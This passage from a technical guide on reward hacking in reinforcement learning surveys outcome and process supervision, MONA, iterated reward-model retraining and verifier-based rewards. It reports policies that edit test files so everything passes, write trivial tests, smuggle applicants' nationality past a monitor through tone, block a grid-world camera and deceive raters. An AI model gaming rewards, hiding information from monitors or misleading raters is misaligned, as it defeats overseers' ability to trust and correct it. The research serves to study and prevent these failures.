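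Expert audits reduce rater error but don't remove it. An expert who only reads the code is still a rater, though a better-qualified one. Running the merge function and comparing its result with the billing ledger provides outcome evidence.

The last column matters most, because the policy's influence on the feedback gets worse with training, while the other faults mostly don't. Suppose a test gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. A policy that solves 70% of its tasks then passes 66% of the time, and one that solves 50% passes 50% of the time. The better policy still scores higher, and running more trials makes the comparison more precise. But suppose the policy can edit the test file so that every program passes. Even with the random errors, it then passes 90% of the time, more than either policy does by honest work. More trials only make this advantage clearer, and because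 training reinforces whatever earns more, the policy learns to cheat more often.

A policy can sometimes manipulate a signal even when it comes from outside the reward model. Laidlaw's team used a toy environment in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts watered plants, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered. Optimizing the proxy cut the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35. A team should therefore check whether the policy can raise any signal it plans to use without improving the result, and assume that it will if there is an easy way to do so.

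### Rewards grounded in the environment

The best-known case for outcome feedback is "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They want AI developers to shift from building on human knowledge to building systems that act in the world and learn from the results, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. A human rater who judges an action before anyone sees its effect can only reward ideas that the rater already recognizes as good, so Silver and Sutton would take rewards from measurements of the environment instead. One of their examples, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by interacting continually with a formal proving system.

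Few goals can be checked automatically the way a proof can, so one proposal is to combine several measurements and let the user adjust how they are combined. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A learned function turns these into a single number that the agent trains on, and the user's reports of satisfaction are used to adjust the function. A small amount of human feedback can then guide a lot of learning from measurements. If the agent pursues a badly chosen measure, the user's complaints should lead to a correction before much harm occurs.

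This arrangement can correct an error in the outcome measure if the user notices it. If the agent raises the step count by sending the user on exhausting walks, the user complains and the step count gets less weight. But if the agent advises the user to wear the tracker while reading in bed, and the tracker records an extra hour of sleep, the user is pleased to see the chart improve. The measurement and the user's feedback then contain the same error, so neither can correct the other.

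Byrnes (2025) makes a broader objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but argues that no one knows how to make them care about human welfare. Adjusting a reward in response to complaints is an example of what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, in which developers watch the agent, notice bad behavior and change the reward. He expects this loop to fail catastrophically once agents are capable enough. An agent can raise a reward based on user feedback by helping the user or by deceiving them, and developers can only penalize the deception they detect. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language, so an agent is rewarded according to what the code computes, even when its developers intended something else.

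A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that developers may have to solve most reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would produce the tools that safety needs. Byrnes partly agreed about the language models of the time. He wrote that if training can teach a model that reaching the right answer to a math problem is good, it can also teach it that flagrant lying is bad, since developers can observe both. His objection concerns future agents that get nearly all their behavior from reinforcement learning. Another commenter expected patches to work in every case developers test until a case arises where the patches fail.

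Both sides accept that the loop can fix faults that people notice in time, so a team working now has to worry most about faults that no one sees and actions that no one can undo. Developers can change the reward after a coding agent writes an ugly function, but changing it after the agent deletes the only copy of a database won't bring the data back. Preventing that kind of harm requires restricting what the agent may do, whatever the reward.

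### The case for rewarding steps

Others would avoid rewarding outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for the research organization Ought, recommend breaking a task into steps that people understand and supervising each step. A literature review, for instance, might involve clarifying the question, searching for papers, checking whether each study was a randomized trial with a low risk of bias, and combining those that pass. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers couldn't test by launching many telescopes but trusted because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

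Ought gives two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, some important tasks have no usable outcomes, such as forecasting the effects of a policy thirty years ahead. Second, a sufficiently capable system will game any outcome measure if corrupting the measure is easier than doing the task. Ought also acknowledges that training a whole system on its final result can almost always do better on any one metric, and that this approach has repeatedly won in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's post thought that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better.

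Developers can mix the two approaches. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest training an AI business adviser on decisions that look good to a human in advance, and using predicted long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good. This limits the damage the predictions can do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a precise version of this idea at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA judges it by

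immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is a prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as sensible.

In the first experiment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for thoroughness, and this grade had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trivial and thorough tests both get a grade of 0.9, and that the program passes all of the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The total reward over both steps is then 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09 with trivial tests and 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing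 step is 0.09 either way, so training doesn't favor trivial tests.

Over ten runs of each method, models given ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. They got higher measured reward, but the programs written by MONA-trained models did better on thorough held-out tests. One artificial feature of the setup was that the team told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to leave room for improvement.

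In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to omit the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that cash flow predicted the recorded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. The outcome record itself was therefore faulty, because it rewarded discrimination.

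With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the doubtful tone led to rejection in the second step. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score was about the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

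In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block falling in. Each block in the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block, then pushed both in for 2 points. MONA avoided this. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but some settings still gave good performance without the hack.

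Combining the two approaches can reintroduce reward hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar's team replaced the overseer's approval of the first step with a test of that step's consequences. A frozen copy of the decision-maker completed the task, and the resulting score served as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. Expert forecasters could cause the same problem, since traders in a prediction market might notice the coded summary, expect a high score and approve it.

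MONA's drawback is that its agents will not learn strategies that work well but look bad to the overseer. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, and an overseer would probably have discouraged it. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues prefer monitoring for hacks and repairing them over using MONA, unless a team can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

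The larger problem with approving single steps is that it brings back rater error. A rater who approved an answer containing the function that treats all blank email addresses as one customer will approve that function just as readily as a step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that just contains the expected test results. Agents also still have an incentive to make their steps look better than they are. Farquhar's team replies that overseers can catch single-step hacks more easily, provided the steps are small enough to evaluate accurately. That is plausible for a loan summary but doubtful for a subtle security flaw. Approval of steps therefore suits tasks where the outcome is easy to corrupt and the steps are easy to judge, while outcome feedback suits tasks where the steps are hard to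 judge but the outcome is hard to corrupt. If the outcome is easy to corrupt and the steps are hard to judge, a team can do little except be cautious and keep the policy near its starting point.

### Choosing a signal for one assistant

A hypothetical team has an assistant that fixes bugs in customers' code. The assistant's reward-model score has risen for weeks, but the share of its fixes that work, measured by random audits, has stayed at 52%.

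The team first checks whether the errors come from the reward model or the raters. It takes 60 high-scoring fixes that failed their tests and finds that the test was at fault in 6. It shows the other 54 to raters, who reject 14 and approve 40. The 14 rejected fixes, about a quarter of the real failures, are reward-model errors, which new labels or a stronger penalty might reduce. The other 40 are rater errors, so the team needs outcome feedback.

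Next the team lists every consequence it can observe and asks how the assistant could improve each measurement without fixing the bug. The tests in the customer's repository are unreliable because the assistant can edit them. A user's click on "accept" is also unreliable, because a confident explanation can persuade the user to click. Hidden tests that run on a separate machine, against a clean copy of the project, are much harder to manipulate. So is the share of bugs that customers reopen within 30 days, though it arrives too late to guide each training step.

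Before training on the hidden tests, the team has experts check their accuracy. The experts investigate 50 fixes that passed and 50 that failed by running the software, and they agree with the tests on 46 of the passes and 44 of the failures. That is good enough for a pilot, although the error rate that training can tolerate depends on whether the tests mostly pass bad fixes or fail good ones.

The team then uses the hidden tests as a training reward, with the KL penalty still in place. It keeps reopened bugs and expert investigations out of training so that they remain independent checks for auditing. The assistant also writes new tests as part of each fix. Counting those tests towards its reward would recreate the problem in the MONA experiment, so reviewers grade them separately and the assistant gets no credit for passing them.

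The team relies on restricted access, not on any reward, to prevent actions that can't be undone. The assistant works on a copy of the project and has no permission to delete customer data.

Finally, the team runs a short pilot and writes down beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose the pass rate on the hidden tests rises from 52% to 61%, but the share of bugs that customers reopen falls only from 18% to 17%. With 400 fixes measured before and after, the first change is probably real, but the second could easily be chance. The tests may be rewarding something customers don't need, so before extending the run, the team asks its experts to examine the fixes that passed the tests but whose bugs customers reopened.

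## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new behaviour

In the bug-fixing team's reward-model errors, faulty fixes scored highly although raters rejected them. An obvious remedy is to add the rejections to the reward model's training data and retrain it. This helps only temporarily, because the policy then shifts to outputs that nobody has labeled.

### Why a fixed reward model decays

More labels on the starting policy's outputs don't solve this problem. As a toy case, suppose that an answer's true value depends only on its length, x hundred words, and equals 6x − x². The value rises until 300 words and falls after that. Suppose too that the reward model can only learn a straight line. If the lengths in its training data are spread symmetrically around an average m, the best-fitting line has a slope of

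6 − 2m

The starting policy writes answers of about 100 words. Longer answers are better near that length, so the reward model learns a slope of +4 per 100 words. The slope stays the same however many such answers people label, and a policy trained on it keeps writing more. By 600 words, the score has risen by 20 while the true value has fallen from 5 to 0. Labels on answers of about 300 words would have given a slope of zero, and the policy would have stopped lengthening its answers there.

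Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't represent human judgment exactly. Training therefore finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data, which is rarely the best for a later policy's outputs. In their demonstration, a policy chose points on a plane with a bumpy reward, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the first policy's choices well, but its ranking got worse as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

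Researchers met this problem before chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on comparisons between short clips, and normally collected new comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, the reward predictor sometimes learned only part of what makes good play in Pong. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same few moves.

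In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied repeated labeling to a chatbot, training new reward models and policies roughly every week. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), they did this because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. Optimizing a policy moves its outputs into that high-scoring range.

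### The loop, step by step

Wolf and colleagues tested the repeated procedure under controlled conditions, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some experiments. They ran four rounds, each with these steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The rater (here the gold model) picks the better answer in each pair.
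3. The developers decide how to combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds.
4. A new reward model, which starts from the same base model every time, learns from the combined labels.
5. The developers choose a starting point for the policy and optimize it against the new reward, here for 6,000 steps.

In step 3, the developers can keep only the newest labels, draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or pool all the labels. This choice mattered a great deal, and pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling needs more computation but no extra labels, since the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000.

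Both the freshness of the labels and their number seem to matter. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest labels had 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first-round model. Yet the policy from the first round collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200, where its gold score turned negative, while the fourth-round policy's score stayed positive. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement must come from where the labels were collected. Mixing old and new labels at a fixed total size did only slightly better than using the new ones alone, so the further advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from having more labels. (Most configurations had eight random seeds, but the newest-only one had four.)

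Developers can also combine the reward models themselves by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the small reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved the most and came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round. But both require running every past reward model on every answer, so pooling the labels is simpler when a team has kept them.

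The choice in step 5 is harder, because each restart point gives something up. One option is to move only part of the way towards the newly trained policy, by setting each parameter to

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × trained policy

With η = 1, the next round continues from the trained policy itself.

| Where the policy restarts | What carries over | Result over four rounds | Drawback |
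|---|---|---|---|
| Original starting policy | Only the labels | Best and most stable gold scores | Each round repeats the optimization, which limits how far the policy can go |
| Part of the way to the last policy | Some of the earlier training | Steady improvement, larger with the bigger reward model | Badly over-optimized runs did not recover |
| Last policy | All of the earlier training | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four | Learned faults persist, and the answers lose variety |

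A better reward model therefore doesn't reliably repair a policy that has already over-optimized. Loss of variety makes recovery harder, since a policy that gives almost the same answer every time has few alternatives for training to reinforce. It probably hurts the labeling too, because a rater learns little from comparing two near-copies. If an audit shows that the policy is past its peak, the developers should roll it back before the next round rather than count on the new reward model to undo the damage.

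Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth, whatever combination of choices was used. Wolf's team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions drifted apart again once the policy's answers had moved well beyond those in the latest labels, and the drift was fastest in the first round. Retraining delays and reduces the divergence but does not eliminate it, so the checks at each checkpoint are still necessary in the last round.

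### Reusing old labels

Every round of the loop needs new labels, and people are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit from the old ones, by giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight is

(new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

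"Old" refers to the policy that wrote the labeled answers. The probabilities of the prompt and the rater's choice cancel out of the fraction, because a rater judges the same two answers in the same way whichever policy wrote them. If A has become three times as likely and B half as likely, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. We train the new reward model to minimize the average of weight × −log P(the rater's choice).

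On average, this weighting reproduces the loss that fresh labels would give, but in practice a few pairs can dominate. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 0.5 and the other 100 have a weight of 50.5, so that the average weight is 1. The effective sample size is usually measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 390, so the 10,000 labels give only about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones.

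Ackermann's team therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments and also capped them. With the exponent alone, a pair that had become a billion times more likely would count only about 2% more than an unchanged pair. The probability of a long answer can change by a factor of far more than a billion, so the weights aren't quite equal, but the correction is much gentler than it would be with the original weights.

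The policy trained on 100,000 samples before each retraining of the reward model. After retraining, the KL penalty measured distance from the current policy instead of the original one, because the new reward model was expected to be accurate near the current policy. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after two retrainings, averaged over three seeds. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. When a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

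Reweighting may not account for most of the gain. In a test with one seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, while moving the reference point of the KL penalty and keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so about two thirds of the total gain came without reweighting. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. A team short of labels could try moving the reference point first, since this requires almost no extra resources, but it also lets the policy move further from its starting point and so calls for closer auditing.

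Reweighting also can't supply judgments that nobody has made. If the policy has started adding invented formatting tags that appear in no labeled answer, reweighting the old comparisons can't show what raters would think of the tags.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Outside language models, developers often write the reward themselves, and it may be right about most situations and badly wrong about a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn only a correction:

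repaired reward = written reward + g

Here g is a neural network that gives a correction for each step the agent takes. In each round, the developers train a policy on the current repaired reward, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, ask people which run of each pair is better, and fit g again to all the preferences collected so far. The loss has three terms:

loss = prediction loss on the preferences
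+ λ₁ × average of (g(A)² + g(B)²) over pairs that the written reward ranks correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly

where g(A) is the total correction over run A. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with people. The λ₂ term settles an ambiguity. Take the traffic task, where rewarding average speed taught the cars to block the on-ramps. Suppose that a run with a blocked ramp scores 10, a run with normal merging scores 6, and people prefer the merging. Adding 5 to the merging run would put the two in the right order, and so would subtracting 5 from the blocking run. The λ₂ term makes the addition costly, so training mostly subtracts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous to some behavior. Both λs shrink over the rounds, which lets the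 preferences prevail if the written reward turns out to have other faults.

They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks that Laidlaw's team had used, with three seeds for each. Within the label budgets they tried, it matched or beat every alternative, including rewards learned from scratch and Laidlaw's divergence penalties, in all four tasks. After two updates it led in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. With the ordinary preference loss alone, the results were worse and much less stable.

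In the pandemic task, preferences can add the political cost that the written reward leaves out, if the people giving them consider it. In these experiments, the preferences reflected that cost because a program generated them from the true reward, with some random noise. The repaired reward was still a proxy, and in the glucose task, training on it for longer than the researchers did during the repair eventually made the results worse.

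In earlier work, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) collected better actions instead of comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, a labeler saw short stretches of play and could replace one of the agent's moves with a better one. The agent learned from both these corrections and an imperfect reward, with corrections on at most 1% of its steps. In the Atari game Boxing, it scored about 2 with the reward alone, 25 with a method that used only corrections, and 62 with both, while the simulated labeler scored 66. The method still performed well when somewhat under a quarter of the corrections were random. However, random mistakes are easier to handle than consistent ones because they don't all push the agent the same way.

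### Taking the labels from a verifier

In step 2 of the loop, a verifier can replace the rater. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for math problems with known answers, and updated the reward model at every training step instead of once per round. Its verifier was a program that finds the final answer in a solution and compares it with the reference answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%). But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, because it often failed to find answers in an unusual format. Of the 738 solutions it rejected, 204 were correct, so a rejection was much weaker evidence than an acceptance.

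The method relies on this asymmetry. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the program picks one of those the verifier accepts to use as the good example. A second language model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the verifier checks that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The policy's reward still comes only from the reward model, since adding the verifier's verdict to the reward is a separate technique.

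The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems for two small language models.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Verifier | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed around step 120 of training, just as its average reward jumped to nearly 1. Scores on a standard benchmark did not predict this collapse. The fixed reward model judged 89.4% of the benchmark's solutions correctly and the updated one stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, yet the policies they trained differed by 19 points. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of other systems' outputs is a very poor predictor of how well it will judge a policy that is optimizing against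 it.

The updated reward model beat the verifier by only about half a point on each language model. This is good evidence that updating prevents a collapse, but it gives little reason to prefer a learned reward where a verifier already works. One weakness is that the method takes its bad examples from another model's rewrites, never from the policy's own exploits. If all 16 solutions to a problem exploit the reward model and none is correct, the verifier will usually accept none of them, and that problem contributes nothing to the update. The updates therefore have to work while the policy still gets some answers right.

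When labels come from outcomes, a pass or a fail means the same thing for every prompt, so the reward model can learn the probability of passing. Developers can then check directly whether responses scored 0.8 pass about 80% of the time. Labels also become easy enough to collect on every batch. However, if the method needs both a pass and a fail on the same prompt, the labels become less informative as the policy improves. With 16 independent attempts per prompt, practically every prompt yields both at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 15% of prompts do at a pass rate of 99%.

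Most importantly, outcome labels replace rater error in the reward model's training data with errors in the outcome measure, and the reward model learns those instead. In the shop example, retraining on test results would lower the score of code that deletes customers without email addresses. But if no test covers customers who share an address, it would also teach the reward model to approve code that merges them.

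### When the reward leaves out something people value

Theory also supports updating a reward repeatedly, even when the reward perfectly measures everything it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The reward includes only some of these attributes. They prove that optimizing any such fixed reward for long enough leaves people arbitrarily badly off, under two main conditions. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low, and the second is that a world changed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

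One of their examples is a video site whose goals are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that revenue is 1, quality 3, diversity 6 and well-being 7.35, for a total of 17.35. The site rewards the system only for revenue and quality. As these rise at the expense of the other two, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. If the system keeps optimizing the same reward, revenue and quality reach 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, so a reward that was useful at first has become harmful.

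The remedy is to choose the rewarded attributes again as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses up. In the example it is 1/(2 × the attribute's current level), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, the site should reward revenue and quality. If the system overshoots and raises them to 6, diversity and well-being fall to about 3.7, and the site should then reward those two instead. They prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes raises the true value as long as the world stays close to the state in which people chose them.

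The proof needs several assumptions. The system has to be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the system might destroy diversity for no gain, there is no guarantee, and the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward, and it must not obstruct the updates. People also have to know which attributes matter most to them in the current state, and how much.

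That last assumption often doesn't hold for raters. If a site's recommendations have become repetitive, raters who look at a week of them will probably notice and mark them down, and the next reward model will give diversity more weight. But raters who overlooked the shop's deleted customers will probably overlook them in the next round too.

Further rounds can make such a fault more common. Suppose that 60% of the starting policy's answers are sound, 20% have an obvious fault and 20% have a hidden one. After several rounds, the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. It scores sound answers 1, obvious faults 0 and hidden faults 1.2, because the answers with hidden faults happen to have slightly more confident explanations, which the raters like. Under the closed-form optimum with β = 0.5, obvious faults fall from 20% of answers to 3%, while hidden faults rise from 20% to 32%. At β =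 0.1, obvious faults practically disappear and hidden faults make up 71% of answers. The reward-model error is zero in both cases, so another round of ratings would leave the scores unchanged.

Experiments by Wolf et al., Ackermann et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. are evidence that fresh or reweighted labels reduce reward-model error. None of them tested rater error, which remains when the new ratings come from the same sort of people.

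## Combining outcome checks with a learned reward

To correct rater error, developers can include outcome evidence in the reward, but a program can rarely check everything that matters. Tests can show whether the shop's merge function keeps customers who have no email address, but not whether the explanation that comes with the code is clear. Developers can combine a verifier and a reward model in four ways. In the table, s is the reward model's score and v is the verifier's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

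| Arrangement | What training maximizes | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | v | Tasks where passing is nearly all that matters, such as math with known answers | Nothing rewards clarity or admitting doubt |
| Weighted sum | (1 − w) × s + w × v | Several desirable properties, none essential | A high score can make up for a failed check |
| Ranking the passes | s for passes, a fixed lower value for failures | An essential property that the check covers well | No signal when nothing passes |
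| Limit | Average s, with a pass rate of at least, say, 95% | Failures that are tolerable up to a known rate | The permitted failures may all be of one kind |

### A verifier in place of the reward model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the result of an outcome check is the entire reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. A checking program gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model. Developers can also reason about what it rewards.

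The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A cap limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and there is usually a KL penalty. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

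If 4 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 3.87 and the failures get −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts. It may still change, because the KL penalty keeps pulling it towards the reference policy, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the information this loses when the policy is a software agent. One failed attempt may have found the bug and another may have searched the wrong file, but both get the same verdict.

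Giving partial credit can work better than rewarding only exact matches. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. One version of the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and two others gave partial credit for overlap with it. Average accuracy rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%. The exact-match reward did worst with every random seed, even when success was measured by exact matches. The paper suggests that partial credit gives GRPO more reward differences within each group to learn from, but doesn't establish this.

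The best-known use of RLVR is in DeepSeek's 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, was trained on two equally weighted rule-based rewards. One rule checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the other checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. The model's accuracy on a 2024 high-school math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the whole process. The second reason also counts against the repeated retraining described in the previous section.

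R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek therefore kept rule-based rewards for math, coding and logic prompts, and used reward models for helpfulness and safety to score answers to general prompts. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek shows one run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming contests fell.

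A verifier may not be necessary for every checkable prompt. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained policies on a mix of math and chat prompts, and found that a single reward model for both kept the gains in math and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation. This result doesn't remove DeepSeek's worry about what happens when optimization continues for longer or at a larger scale.

### Adding the two scores

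When both signals apply to the same answer, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Suppose that a wrong but polished answer scores 0.9 on the reward model and a right but clumsy one scores 0.2. If the verifier has weight w and the reward model has weight 1 − w, the totals are

wrong answer: (1 − w) × 0.9

right answer: (1 − w) × 0.2 + w

The right answer wins only if w > 0.7 × (1 − w), which means that w must exceed 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

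In general, if the reward model scores a wrong answer higher than a correct one by g, the verifier's weight has to exceed g/(1 + g). A gap of 3, for example, requires a weight above 0.75. Reward-model scores often have no upper limit, so g can grow, and training favors the wrong answers with the highest scores. A weight that was large enough for the starting policy may therefore become too small during training.

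Even when the correct answer has the higher total reward, the trained policy can still give the wrong one fairly often. Suppose the starting policy gives each of the two answers half the time, and w is 0.5. The wrong answer then has a total reward of 0.45 and the correct one 0.6. Under the closed-form optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy gives the correct answer 82% of the time. With only the verifier's term, still weighted by 0.5, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

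*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of this kind to score general chatbot answers. A language model reads the prompt and decides which of two checks apply. The factuality check finds the claims on which two answers differ and looks for evidence about only those claims, which saves many searches. The instruction check extracts requirements such as a maximum length, then writes and runs a short program to test each one. The system adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM, with every weight set to 1.

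ArmoRM alone picked the better of two answers 56.5% of the time on average over three benchmarks, and the combined system did so 72.5% of the time. On the hard chat pairs in one benchmark, ArmoRM was right 34.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the combined system was right 60.2% of the time.

Each check mostly improved accuracy on the property it tested. When Peng's team replaced the factuality check with a single overall score from a language model, accuracy on one benchmark with factual errors fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, while accuracy on instruction-following fell by only 2 points. Replacing the instruction check cut instruction-following accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4% and left accuracy on the factual benchmark about the same.

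The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. A version of the system that uses less compute chose the pairs from the policy's own answers.

| Who chose the training pairs | Trivia questions | Following instructions | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.8% | 43.3% | 5.2 |
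| ArmoRM alone | 51.6% | 52.7% | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM plus the two checks | 55.3% | 58.2% | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices improved the conversation score but made the policy worse at trivia. Adding the checks prevented that loss without lowering the conversation score. The factuality check is weaker outside evidence than it may appear, because by default it relied on the language model's stored knowledge. Without a search, it is another model's judgment and may share the reward model's mistakes. Using web search slightly reduced the system's average accuracy, from 72.5% to 70.3%.

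### Ranking only the answers that pass

A team can avoid choosing a weight by using the reward model to rank only the answers that pass. If failures get 0 and passes get 1 plus a reward model score between 0 and 1, the clumsy right answer from the example gets 1.2, and the wrong one gets 0 no matter how polished it is.

The drawback appears on difficult prompts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. They then all get a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them, even if the reward model could distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

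HERO, a method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed at Meta for math problems, ranks the failures as well but keeps them below the passes. It separates the answers to a prompt into passes and failures. Within each set, it measures where an answer's score falls between the lowest and the highest:

position = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score − lowest score)

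failed answer: −a + 2a × position

passed answer: 1 − a + 2a × position

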